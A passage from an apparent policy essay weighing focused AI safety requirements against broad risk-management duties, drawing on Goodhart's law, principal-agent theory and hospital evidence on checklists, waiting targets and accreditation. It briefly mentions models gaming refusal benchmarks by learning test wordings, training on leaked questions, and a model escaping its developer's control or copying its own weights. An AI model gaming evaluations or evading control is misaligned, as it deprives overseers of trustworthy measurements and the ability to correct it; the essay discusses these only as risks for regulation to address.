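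A short list of requirements can also help companies focus their safety work. Few people are qualified to do this work, and a company that must document every conceivable risk may use up their time on minor ones. But a short list helps only if lawmakers have chosen the right risks to cover.

Finally, focused requirements make it harder for firms to comply only on paper. Coglianese and Crum concede that firms under a broad duty may produce their analyses and plans merely as a formality, and they recommend audits to prevent this. Audits that check only compliance, like those in Illinois, would not solve the problem.

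Schuett and colleagues worry that specific rules encourage companies to tick boxes and exploit loopholes. They cite Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to emit less during official tests. But companies can also evade broader duties, such as writing a risk plan, and grudging compliance with these may change nothing. A company that grudgingly follows a sensible rule about storing model weights still makes them harder to steal.

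Schuett and colleagues assume that competition leads developers to spend too little on safety, but are unsure which approach this favours. Regulators who cannot trust a company to choose its own precautions probably cannot trust it to respect a rule's purpose either.

The two sides partly agree. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules where both the hazard and the remedy are clear. For example, a law could require a chatbot to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. They would keep a general duty to manage risk alongside such rules. The two sides still disagree about how many catastrophic risks people understand well enough for targeted rules.

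### Goodhart's law

Many focused requirements depend on a metric, and metrics tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve them. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen. All four could affect a rule that a model must refuse at least 99 percent of the requests in a named test on biological weapons:

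- Regressional: every test is partly a matter of luck. Some models will pass because the questions happened to suit them, so the models that pass will on average be less safe than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores may fail for very high ones. A model might get from 50 to 90 percent by recognising dangerous requests better, but from 90 to 99 percent by learning the odd wording of the last few questions.
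- Causal: high scores and safety may have had a common cause. Perhaps the companies with the best scores used to be those with large safety teams, which also caught misuse after release. Forcing other companies to raise their scores would not give them such teams.
- Adversarial: a developer may cheat, for example by training its model on leaked test questions.

Secret questions would help against cheating but do little about the other three problems. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no metric can avoid the regressional problem, because every inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes.

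Goodhart's law is a weaker objection to requirements that are close to the actual goal. Keeping weights on isolated machines makes theft harder whether or not the company cares about safety, while a refusal score is only indirectly connected to preventing an attack. Broad frameworks face the same problem, since most of them use test results to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold. How much gaming to expect is an empirical question, and hospital targets provide some of the evidence.

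### When only some of the work can be measured

Even an accurate metric can do harm by drawing effort away from work it doesn't measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use a model to predict when this will happen. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. They cite the controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

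In one version of the model, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is careful. The builder's effort is interchangeable, so any hour he spends on speed is taken from care. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, the builder will put all his effort there, because care earns him nothing. Under a flat fee, he is indifferent between the two and will divide his time as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the flat fee is better, even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

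The proof assumes that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and that a job done with no care at all is worthless. A regulator threatens fines instead of paying bonuses, but the logic is similar. If a developer would do some safety work without the threat of a fine, and the unmeasured part of that work is indispensable, a fine tied only to the measured part could make things worse.

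#### A worked example

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to spend on safety. It can spend them on securing its model weights, which an inspector can measure, or on studying how a model might escape human control, which nobody can yet measure well. Let *m* be the effort on the measured task and *u* the effort on the unmeasured one, and let the total reduction in risk be

√*m* + √*u*

Because of the square roots, each extra unit on a task adds less benefit than the one before, so the best use of ten units is an even split, which gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. If a focused requirement shifts all ten units to security, the benefit is √10 = 3.16, which is more than a quarter less.

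But a broad duty is hard to enforce, so the developer may do less than ten units of work under it. If the developer does only four, split evenly, the result is √2 + √2 = 2.83. The focused requirement then produces a better result despite the distortion, because the developer does much more work under it.

This result assumes that the two tasks matter equally, that neither depends on the other, and that all the measured effort goes into real security. It also assumes that the focused requirement leaves no effort for the unmeasured task, which disadvantages that approach. If the developer spent even one of its ten units on studying control, the focused total would rise from 3.16 to 4. Other changes can easily favour the broad duty, as the table shows.

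| Change to the example | Focused requirement | Broad duty | When the broad duty does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 2.83 | |
| The broad duty elicits six units | 3.16 | 3.46 | It elicits more than five units |
| Three of the ten measured units go into gaming | 2.65 | 2.83 | More than two units go into gaming |
| The unmeasured task matters 1.5 times as much | 3.16 | 3.54 | It matters more than about 1.24 times as much |
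| Each task is useless without the other, so the total is √(*m* × *u*) | 0 | 2.00 | Whenever the focused requirement leaves nothing for the unmeasured task |

The last row includes Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that the unmeasured work is essential. This assumption may be realistic for AI, since perfectly secure weights would not help much if the model escaped its developer's control. For largely separate risks, such as theft by criminals and misuse by customers, adding the benefits seems more reasonable.

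#### Ways around the trade-off

If the law required the developer to spend six units on security and the developer spent the other four on control, the total would be 4.45, almost as good as the total from the ideal split. The difficulty is getting the developer to spend those four units well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another whose pay depends less on results. In AI, a law could fine developers for security lapses, while outside evaluators, paid a fixed fee whatever they found, searched for dangers that nobody had listed. The licensed verifiers in H.R. 9925 could play a role similar to that of these evaluators.

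An employer can also encourage unmeasured work by restricting whatever competes with it. At a frontier developer, safety research competes mainly with the pressure to release the next model. The waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed would reduce that pressure without requiring anyone to measure the research.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding measured work becomes more attractive when that work makes unmeasured work easier. For example, detailed logs of who or what has accessed the model weights would help a developer catch both human thieves and a model trying to copy itself. Focused requirements that support other safety work in this way should cause less distortion.

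### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose introducing the two approaches in sequence to get the benefits of both. Governments would begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply. Some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their own expertise. As good practices emerged, more specific rules would replace the principles. The sequence would vary between requirements, and some, such as a list of facts that developers must report about their models, could be specific from the start.

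The proposal rests on seven assumptions, including that many safety practices are immature, that regulators lack expertise, and that the companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues say that more specific rules might be preferable if adequate safeguards already existed, if academics or others could develop them as well as the companies can, or if legal certainty were a main goal. They also acknowledge that US nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later becoming more principle-based.

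This plan is most likely to fail if AI progresses rapidly, because good practices may not mature before models become dangerous. Suppose they take three years to emerge and regulators take two more to turn them into rules. If a model that can help novices make biological weapons arrives in year two, only the principles and the people enforcing them can limit the damage. Practices may also never settle if each generation of models makes the previous safeguards obsolete.

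Some evidence supports this second worry. Two years after Schuett and colleagues made their proposal, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributed to rapid technological change. It also found that some emerging practices conflict with established risk management. The paper warns that a subject with few known problems may simply be one that researchers have barely explored, so even such a subject may not be ready for detailed rules.

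Fast progress also makes early rules obsolete sooner, so it does not clearly favour them. The best candidates for early rules are measures that should remain useful however models change, such as reporting incidents, protecting weights and giving evaluators access. Ziosi and colleagues offer another way to choose, separating problems on which experts disagree from those where experts agree on a practice but companies have not adopted it. Governments have little reason to wait for more consensus on the second kind.

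For everything else, the plan depends on how quickly governments can hire people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. California's law adopts the flexible duties that Schuett and colleagues recommend but not the close oversight meant to accompany them, since no official can reject a weak framework.

### Whether existing frameworks deserve confidence

A plan that begins with broad principles relies heavily on the frameworks that developers write for themselves. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that these frameworks promise much more than they can deliver. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for warning about superintelligent AI, but the views are their own. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between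 December 2023 and March 2025.

Critics' main complaint about the five company frameworks is that they list particular risks but never estimate the total. A developer can fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect it in testing, or fail to contain it. Suppose a new model has such an ability, and the developer has a 95 percent chance of having anticipated it, a 90 percent chance of detecting it if it was anticipated, and a 90 percent chance of containing it if it is detected. The chance that all three steps succeed is only 77 percent. None of the frameworks included a process for making such estimates or a limit on how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

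Collman and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive models. Anthropic acknowledged the danger but said it was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. It also promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer could justify leaving out persuasion by showing that the risk was low, but not by saying that it did not understand the risk.

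One objection is that any figure for the total risk would be a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this but argue that others can criticise and improve a guess once it is public. They add that NASA regularly publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure. But a precise number based on little evidence could create false confidence, especially if the company that produced it wants to release the model.

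The companies have since revised their frameworks, but the complaint isn't entirely out of date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the next version of Google DeepMind's framework lower than the earlier one for how it defined tolerable risk.

None of this favors focused requirements, since a law that covered only weight security and incident reports would reveal even less about the total risk. The argument supports a more demanding framework, in which developers must estimate the danger from things they have not thought of and stop if it is too high. Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to show that continued development is reckless, which would give companies strong reasons not to publish them. If they are right about these incentives, someone other than the developer will have to require and check the estimates.

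### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Some people who consider the current laws far too weak still support them because they hope these laws will make stronger ones possible. A modest law can create an office with staff who understand AI, identify which companies to watch, and reveal alarming incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan think gathering evidence about the risks is arguably the main purpose of frontier AI regulation for now. Supporting a modest bill also has little downside when no stronger bill is competing with it.

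Others fear that a weak law will take the place of a strong one. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can point to their published frameworks as proof that they are already regulated. Campaigners also have limited time, and working on a weak bill leaves them less of it for a better one. This matters more if dangerous models are only a few years away, because there may be time for only one serious attempt at legislation.

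There is little evidence on whether passing a narrow law makes a broader one more likely. Psychologists have studied a related effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one, but a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results. Those experiments tested individuals, while legislatures also face lobbying, elections and events. The record of American state laws is mixed too. Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory, but New York's legislators weakened their own bill.

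A law's wording can make later improvement easier or harder. The original H.R. 9925 would have barred states from adding duties beyond a weak federal standard, whereas the November rewrite would let them add more.

Whether a law leads to stronger regulation may also depend on the type of duty it imposes. Incident reports give legislators new facts whether or not the company wants stronger regulation. A duty to follow one's own framework is less likely to lead to stronger rules, because a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would limit that incentive.

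## Studies of safety practices, targets and accreditation in hospitals

Hospitals have tried both focused requirements and comprehensive frameworks, and because they record infections and deaths, researchers can check the results. Health authorities have promoted single practices such as a surgical checklist, set limits on waiting times, and inspected whole hospitals against broad standards. Each study below examines one kind of measure, so none compares the two approaches directly. Several show how easily a study without a comparison group can overstate a measure's success.

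### Catheter infections in Michigan

Many intensive care patients receive drugs through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can travel along the tube into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of up to 28,000 deaths a year from these infections in American intensive care units (ICUs).

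The Michigan Keystone project invited every hospital in the state with an adult ICU to take part. Staff agreed to follow five practices: washing their hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin when inserting catheters, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Each ICU had a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, a cart with all the supplies, and a checklist. Colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step, except in emergencies. The teams also received regular figures on infections in their own ICUs.

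The mean infection rate across 103 ICUs fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter in place) after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were then reporting no infections. After adjusting for hospital size and teaching status, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a reduction of 66 percent.

But the study had no comparison group. The ICUs volunteered and chose when to start, and the researchers collected no data from units that stayed out. They argued that other states had not seen similar falls at the time, and that the participating units held 85 percent of Michigan's ICU beds. In addition, 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they began the programme immediately. The missing figures probably do not explain the result, since the fall was larger, at 85 percent, in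 the 53 units with continuous data.

It is also unclear which part of the project worked, or what the checklist would have achieved alone. The researchers did not observe whether staff followed the five practices, and the same ICUs were introducing a sheet of daily goals for each patient and a wider programme to improve their safety culture. Keystone therefore combined a narrow, measurable aim with broader changes in how the units worked.

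Later research suggests that much of the benefit was real. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* found that infection rates stayed low in the units that kept reporting after the first 18 months. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies with comparison groups. One compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region and found that deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, though there was no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. The other, a randomised trial outside Michigan, found that infections fell faster in hospitals using the programme than the general trend would explain.

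### England's attempt to match Michigan

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version of the Michigan project, called Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011. Almost all of the country's adult ICUs joined, in four groups that started at different times, so units that had not yet started could serve as a comparison, which the original had lacked.

Infection rates fell during the programme, but the programme may not have been the cause. The first group of adult ICUs started with a mean of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and by the end the rate across all adult units was 1.48, 60 percent lower. Units waiting to join improved just as fast as those already in the programme, and each new group began at roughly the rate the previous one had reached after its training. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, which the programme did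 not target, also fell.

A before-and-after comparison like Michigan's would have attributed the whole 60 percent fall to the programme. The English design showed that most or all of the fall might have happened anyway. This weakens the original Michigan study as evidence, because that study could not have detected such a trend, but it doesn't show that Keystone failed. The Michigan units started with twice the infection rate and the checklist was new to them, whereas England's health department had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007. Matching Michigan therefore tested whether another programme would add much once hospitals already knew what to do.

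Dixon-Woods and colleagues investigated why the Matching Michigan programme added so little. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 ICUs, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their care. Those in five units said it had strengthened work they had already begun, and those in the other eleven attributed little or nothing to it. In many of these eleven, staff thought they had already solved the problem, and a file in one unit had been retitled from "Matching Michigan" to "Exceeding Michigan" by hand.

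Staff often did not use the checklist. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should complete it while inserting the catheter, and only two did so consistently. Hygiene during insertion was still mostly very good, including in the two units outside the programme, so hospitals had evidently found several ways to adopt the practices.

Staff in England also distrusted the programme's origins. It came from a government agency, after years of infection targets that many staff found punitive, and some feared that managers would use the data against them. Michigan's project came from a university and the state hospital association. Its teams met regularly for months, while the English units rarely met after their training. Where the English programme did work, respected senior doctors had usually persuaded their colleagues and followed the rules themselves.

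This explanation of the weak result is plausible but unproven. It rests largely on what staff believed had influenced them, and the sample of 17 units was small. Julian Bion, a co-author, had also helped to lead the programme.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and at the end of the operation. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent of operations and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

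The checklist study was also a before-and-after comparison, and its effect was surprisingly large for such a simple tool. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item, and that experts disagree about whether the checklist or an accompanying change in culture caused the improvement.

Governments acted before this question was answered. England's patient safety agency told all hospitals in England and Wales to adopt the WHO surgical checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010.

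*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, leaving a gap around the change. The study covered 109,341 operations before adoption and 106,370 after. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age, other illnesses and type of surgery.

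| Outcome after surgery | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 3.11% | 3.14% |
| Average length of stay | 5.11 days | 5.07 days |

Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit that the study did not detect. If the small difference in the table were real, there would have been about 64 fewer deaths in the second group. But the result makes it unlikely that the checklist nearly halves deaths in ordinary use.

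The Ontario study did not include hospitals without a checklist for comparison, and its administrative records may have missed complications. About 60 percent of the operations were day surgery, where deaths are rare, so a checklist could prevent few deaths among those patients. However, deaths also did not fall significantly among emergency patients, about 4 percent of whom died.

The most common objection is that the hospitals were not really using the checklist. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, found this hard to believe. Hospitals usually chose their own coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to decide whether a team had completed the list, and someone can tick every box even if the surgeon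 doesn't pause to listen.

Audits elsewhere show that checklist use can be much less consistent. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026) found no completed checklist for 38 percent of emergency operations at one neurosurgical centre in Nepal. This is weak evidence about Canadian hospitals, but it shows why an outside check is more useful than a hospital's own figure.

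Reviews of the wider research remain inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) covered 25 studies and found benefits in some but not others. In one of them, an American study, infections after bowel surgery halved while overall deaths did not change. A later review of 13 studies, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), drew mostly on before-and-after and cohort studies. More studies of this kind cannot settle the question if many share the weakness that Matching Michigan exposed.

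#### Volunteers and mandates

Safety practices may work better when people choose them than when governments impose them. The Michigan units volunteered, and Urbach and colleagues thought teams might use a checklist less carefully when they had no choice. But they also pointed out that the only studies to match the WHO's results had included team training or a more comprehensive safety system, so choice may not be the only explanation.

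Their own data complicate this explanation. The researchers expected early adopters to be more enthusiastic and so to benefit more, but hospitals that introduced the checklist early did no better than those that introduced it late. Also, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an educational programme or some other special measure to introduce it, so most had not simply handed out a form. However, the adoption date is only a rough guide to enthusiasm, and the study did not measure the quality of the training.

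The comparison between voluntary and compulsory adoption is also confounded. Ontario had a mandate, but it also differed from the eight WHO hospitals in its patients, its types of surgery and its much lower death rate. Matching Michigan is hard to classify because hospitals agreed to join but many staff felt that the government had imposed it. A fair test would randomly assign some hospitals to a mandate and others to a voluntary programme with the same training.

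Ontario required hospitals to report the share of operations in which they used a checklist, and the hospitals reported nearly perfect figures. The more secure conclusion is that these figures could not show whether a team had discussed the risks or only filled in a form.

### England's four-hour limit

A waiting-time target requires a result and lets the hospital decide how to achieve it. In 2004, England required emergency departments to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours of arrival, and it later reduced the share to 95 percent. Hospitals that missed the target faced financial penalties, and their managers risked losing their jobs, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

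*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studied the target's effects without a comparison group of exempt hospitals. It used bunching, a method for detecting an unnatural cluster of cases on the favourable side of a limit. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one ten-minute period to the next. Suppose this pattern predicts that 100 patients would leave in the last ten minutes before the limit, but 160 leave. The extra 60 are probably patients whom staff would otherwise have kept longer. The researchers can then compare treatment and deaths around the limit with what a smooth pattern would predict.

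They estimated that the target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes. Doctors also carried out more treatment and admitted more patients to hospital wards. Deaths among affected patients within 30 days fell by 14 percent. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary of the same research, reports that deaths within a year fell by 0.3 percentage points, from 9 to 8.7 percent. This is a relative fall of only about 3 percent, because many more patients die over a year than within 30 days. It still implied about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, because so many patients were affected. The cost was £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained, about what the NHS routinely pays for treatments.

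The extra admissions might look like cheating, because moving a patient to a ward ends the recorded wait whether or not the patient needs a bed. They might also have saved lives, if some of those patients would otherwise have gone home too early. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers compare groups of patients to see whether shorter waits or extra admissions explain the fall in deaths. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits had shortened most, while larger increases in admissions did not go with larger falls in deaths. This suggests that the shorter waits helped, though the researchers acknowledge that the comparison between groups is not causal.

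The whole estimate depends on how accurately the study reconstructed what would have happened without a target. If doctors near the deadline hurried patients who were already likely to survive, and the method did not fully account for this, the estimate would exaggerate the benefit. A later study of delays, also observational, is consistent with a benefit. It covered more than five million English patients and found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*.

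### Gains and gaming together

The four-hour limit was part of a much larger system in which, from 2001 to 2005, the government gave each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or ambulances) an annual rating from zero to three stars. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe this as a process of naming and shaming that depended heavily on a few key targets. In a longer article, *What's measured is what matters*, they call the combination of targets and threats "targets and terror". They argue that it relied on the assumptions that the measured part of a service could stand for the whole and that gaming did not matter.

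Their examples show that both assumptions could fail. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to fall within the limit. In some services, the recorded times had a spike at eight minutes that is hard to explain by faster responses. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count, and some patients lost their sight as a result.

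These two cases call for different remedies. An auditor with access to the original call records could expose false response times. An audit of the eye hospital's figures for new patients might find no errors, because the harm came from diverting effort to the measured work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. To find that harm, someone would have had to examine the care that the target left out.

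Waiting times nevertheless fell. Nicholas Timmins, a health policy writer quoted by LSE, says there is "no doubt" that targets and terror worked in England by making managers concentrate on waits. Bevan also compared England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whose health services were very similar but were governed differently. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* presents this comparison as valuable because governments rarely have good experimental evidence. The comparison is useful, but it covers only four countries, which could have differed in other ways. Hospitals also had reason to manipulate the official waiting times.

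The evidence on deaths is especially important because a clerk can improve a hospital's waiting figures by changing a departure time, but can't keep a patient alive that way. If Gruber and colleagues' estimate is roughly right, the four-hour target produced a real benefit even though it distorted some medical decisions. Gains and gaming therefore probably occurred together in the English system, although the clearest examples of gaming come from targets other than the four-hour one, and nobody has measured the total harm gaming caused.

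The balance may also change over time. In the newspaper article *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, Galloway, an emergency doctor, alleges that hospitals have more recently manipulated the four-hour figures at the expense of the sickest patients. This is one doctor's account and does not estimate how common the practice is. But a target that once pushed hospitals to treat everyone faster could do harm if hospitals can no longer meet it honestly and start giving priority to the patients who are easiest to discharge.

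### Accreditation and inspection

Accreditation is the closest equivalent in these studies to a comprehensive framework. An outside body examines a hospital's staff, policies and procedures against standards that cover most of its work. The match is imperfect because accreditors write many of the standards, whereas a management-based rule leaves more of the choices to the regulated organisation.

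American hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must either be privately accredited or pass a state inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection. The study used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals.

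| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and patients rated state-inspected hospitals higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which dominates the market, did no better overall than those accredited by its smaller rivals. Lam and colleagues concluded that private accreditation was not associated with lower mortality and questioned whether it deserved so much money and emphasis.

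The result on medical deaths is less reassuring for state inspection than this conclusion suggests. The difference of 0.4 percentage points missed the study's threshold for statistical significance, which the researchers had tightened because they were testing several outcomes. But the data cannot rule out a real difference of that size, which would mean four more deaths per thousand patients.

The two groups also differed greatly. Almost three-quarters of the state-inspected hospitals were small, remote hospitals with special federal status, compared with about one in eight of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. Lam and colleagues expected better-funded hospitals to choose accreditation. This should have made accreditation look more effective than it was, so the absence of a clear benefit is somewhat more persuasive.

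Most importantly, inspectors examined both groups of hospitals, so the study did not compare broad oversight with none. If both systems prevented the worst care equally well, the two groups would have similar death rates even though oversight was saving many lives.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. He cited a tally of 170 studies, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. Such a tally counts weak and strong studies equally. Many of the studies also measure whether hospitals follow recommended procedures, which accreditors check directly, and some were written by people with a stake in the result. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011),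 for example, came from a team most of whom worked for the Joint Commission. According to Lam and colleagues, it found marginally better procedures in accredited hospitals.

Research on patients' health is more favourable to accreditation than Lam's study alone suggests. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) found 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none reported overall harm. Several compared hospitals that fully met the standards with hospitals that met them less well, but good management could explain both the compliance and the better outcomes. A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, avoided that problem by following the same hospitals over time. Deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after accreditation,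 but they might already have been falling as treatment improved.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during a Joint Commission inspection with patients admitted in the surrounding weeks. The hospitals didn't know the date in advance, so the two groups should have been similar. Lam and colleagues report that mortality in this study was lower in the week of the inspection and then returned to its previous level. The finding suggests that staff can provide safer care when someone is watching, but that an occasional visit does not produce a lasting improvement. It does not show which of the many things staff did differently was responsible.

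#### What randomised evidence exists

In a review for the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, Flodgren and colleagues looked for rigorous studies of external inspection. They found only two that met their criteria and could draw no firm conclusions from them, according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015).

Salmon and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an accreditation programme in 20 South African public hospitals. Hospitals in the programme came to meet many more of its standards than the others did, but the trial found little clear effect on its separate measures of the quality of care. Twenty hospitals are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and changes in management may take years to affect patients. Still, the trial shows that an organisation can become much better at meeting broad standards without any visible improvement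 in the results those standards are supposed to produce.

The other study followed rates of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, before and after English inspectors began checking hospitals' infection control. The inspections were narrower than accreditation. Hospitals were also under other pressure to reduce infections at the time, so any fall would be hard to attribute to the inspectors.

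### Programmes with one part or several

Squires and colleagues (2014) brought together systematic reviews of attempts to change how health professionals behave. Some attempts used a single method, such as reminders. Others were "multifaceted", combining methods such as training, reminders and feedback on performance. They found no compelling evidence that multifaceted programmes worked better than those using a single method.

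This result concerns the number of methods used to change behaviour, so supporters of focused requirements could easily misread it. The choice between a focused requirement and a comprehensive framework is mainly about how many risks a duty covers. A hospital might use training, reminders and feedback to achieve one narrow aim, such as better hand washing. Keystone's work on catheters also used several methods, but it targeted a single kind of infection. A government could also use one method, such as an annual inspection, to enforce a duty covering every danger in a hospital.

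The comparison may also be confounded, because people who design programmes may use several methods when they expect resistance and only one when the change is easy. Multifaceted programmes could then look no better on average even if each additional method helped. Most of these programmes also tried to persuade or assist individual doctors and nurses, who already had professional reasons to follow good practice, whereas a regulator has to influence whole organisations, some of which would rather not comply.

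## Studies of disease programmes, health treaties and pandemic preparedness

Since the late 1970s, public health officials have argued over whether poor countries should build general services that can deal with any health problem or concentrate on a few diseases that have cheap remedies. Researchers have since studied a large programme against a single disease, a treaty on tobacco, and an index of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic. None of these studies is randomised, and most compare countries, which differ in far more ways than hospitals do.

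### General services or a few diseases

The World Health Organization (WHO) spent its early decades on technical campaigns against single diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and smallpox, according to *Disease in a Debt Crisis*. In 1978, a conference at Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, set a much broader aim. Its declaration called for essential care that every family could reach, at a cost the country could afford, with communities participating fully in decisions. *Integrated primary health care in low- and middle-income countries* notes that some of the strategies that followed also covered education, agriculture and engineering.

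Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren replied in 1979 with a proposal for "selective" primary care. As *Resolving the vertical versus horizontal conundrum* recounts, they agreed that comprehensive care was the best solution but thought it was too broad to be achievable, so they proposed a short list of highly cost-effective measures as an interim strategy. The timing helped them. *Health systems frameworks in their political context* describes how the recession after the 1973 oil crisis had reduced enthusiasm for large investments in health, and how funders at a 1979 conference in Bellagio, Italy, wanted measures that were easy to carry out and count.

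Selective programmes for immunisation, family planning and child health quickly reached many people. But *The 2018 Astana Declaration on Primary Health Care, is it useful?* points out that they also took decisions away from communities. Programmes limited to a few conditions also don't help patients with other illnesses.

A more serious charge is that single-disease programmes drain resources from general services. Suppose a foreign donor opens an HIV clinic that pays nurses twice as much as the general clinic next door. Some nurses will move, and the general clinic may have to turn away children with malaria. The donor's figures will still look excellent because they count only HIV patients. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of distortion. But a single-disease programme could also help general services by paying for laboratories that every patient can use, and by freeing hospital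 beds when HIV treatment succeeds.

Walsh and Warren put specific measures first and broader ones later, the reverse of the order Schuett and colleagues propose for AI regulation. Vaccines already worked in 1979, and countries lacked the money for general services, whereas Schuett and colleagues assume that many AI safeguards are still immature.

### PEPFAR and adult deaths

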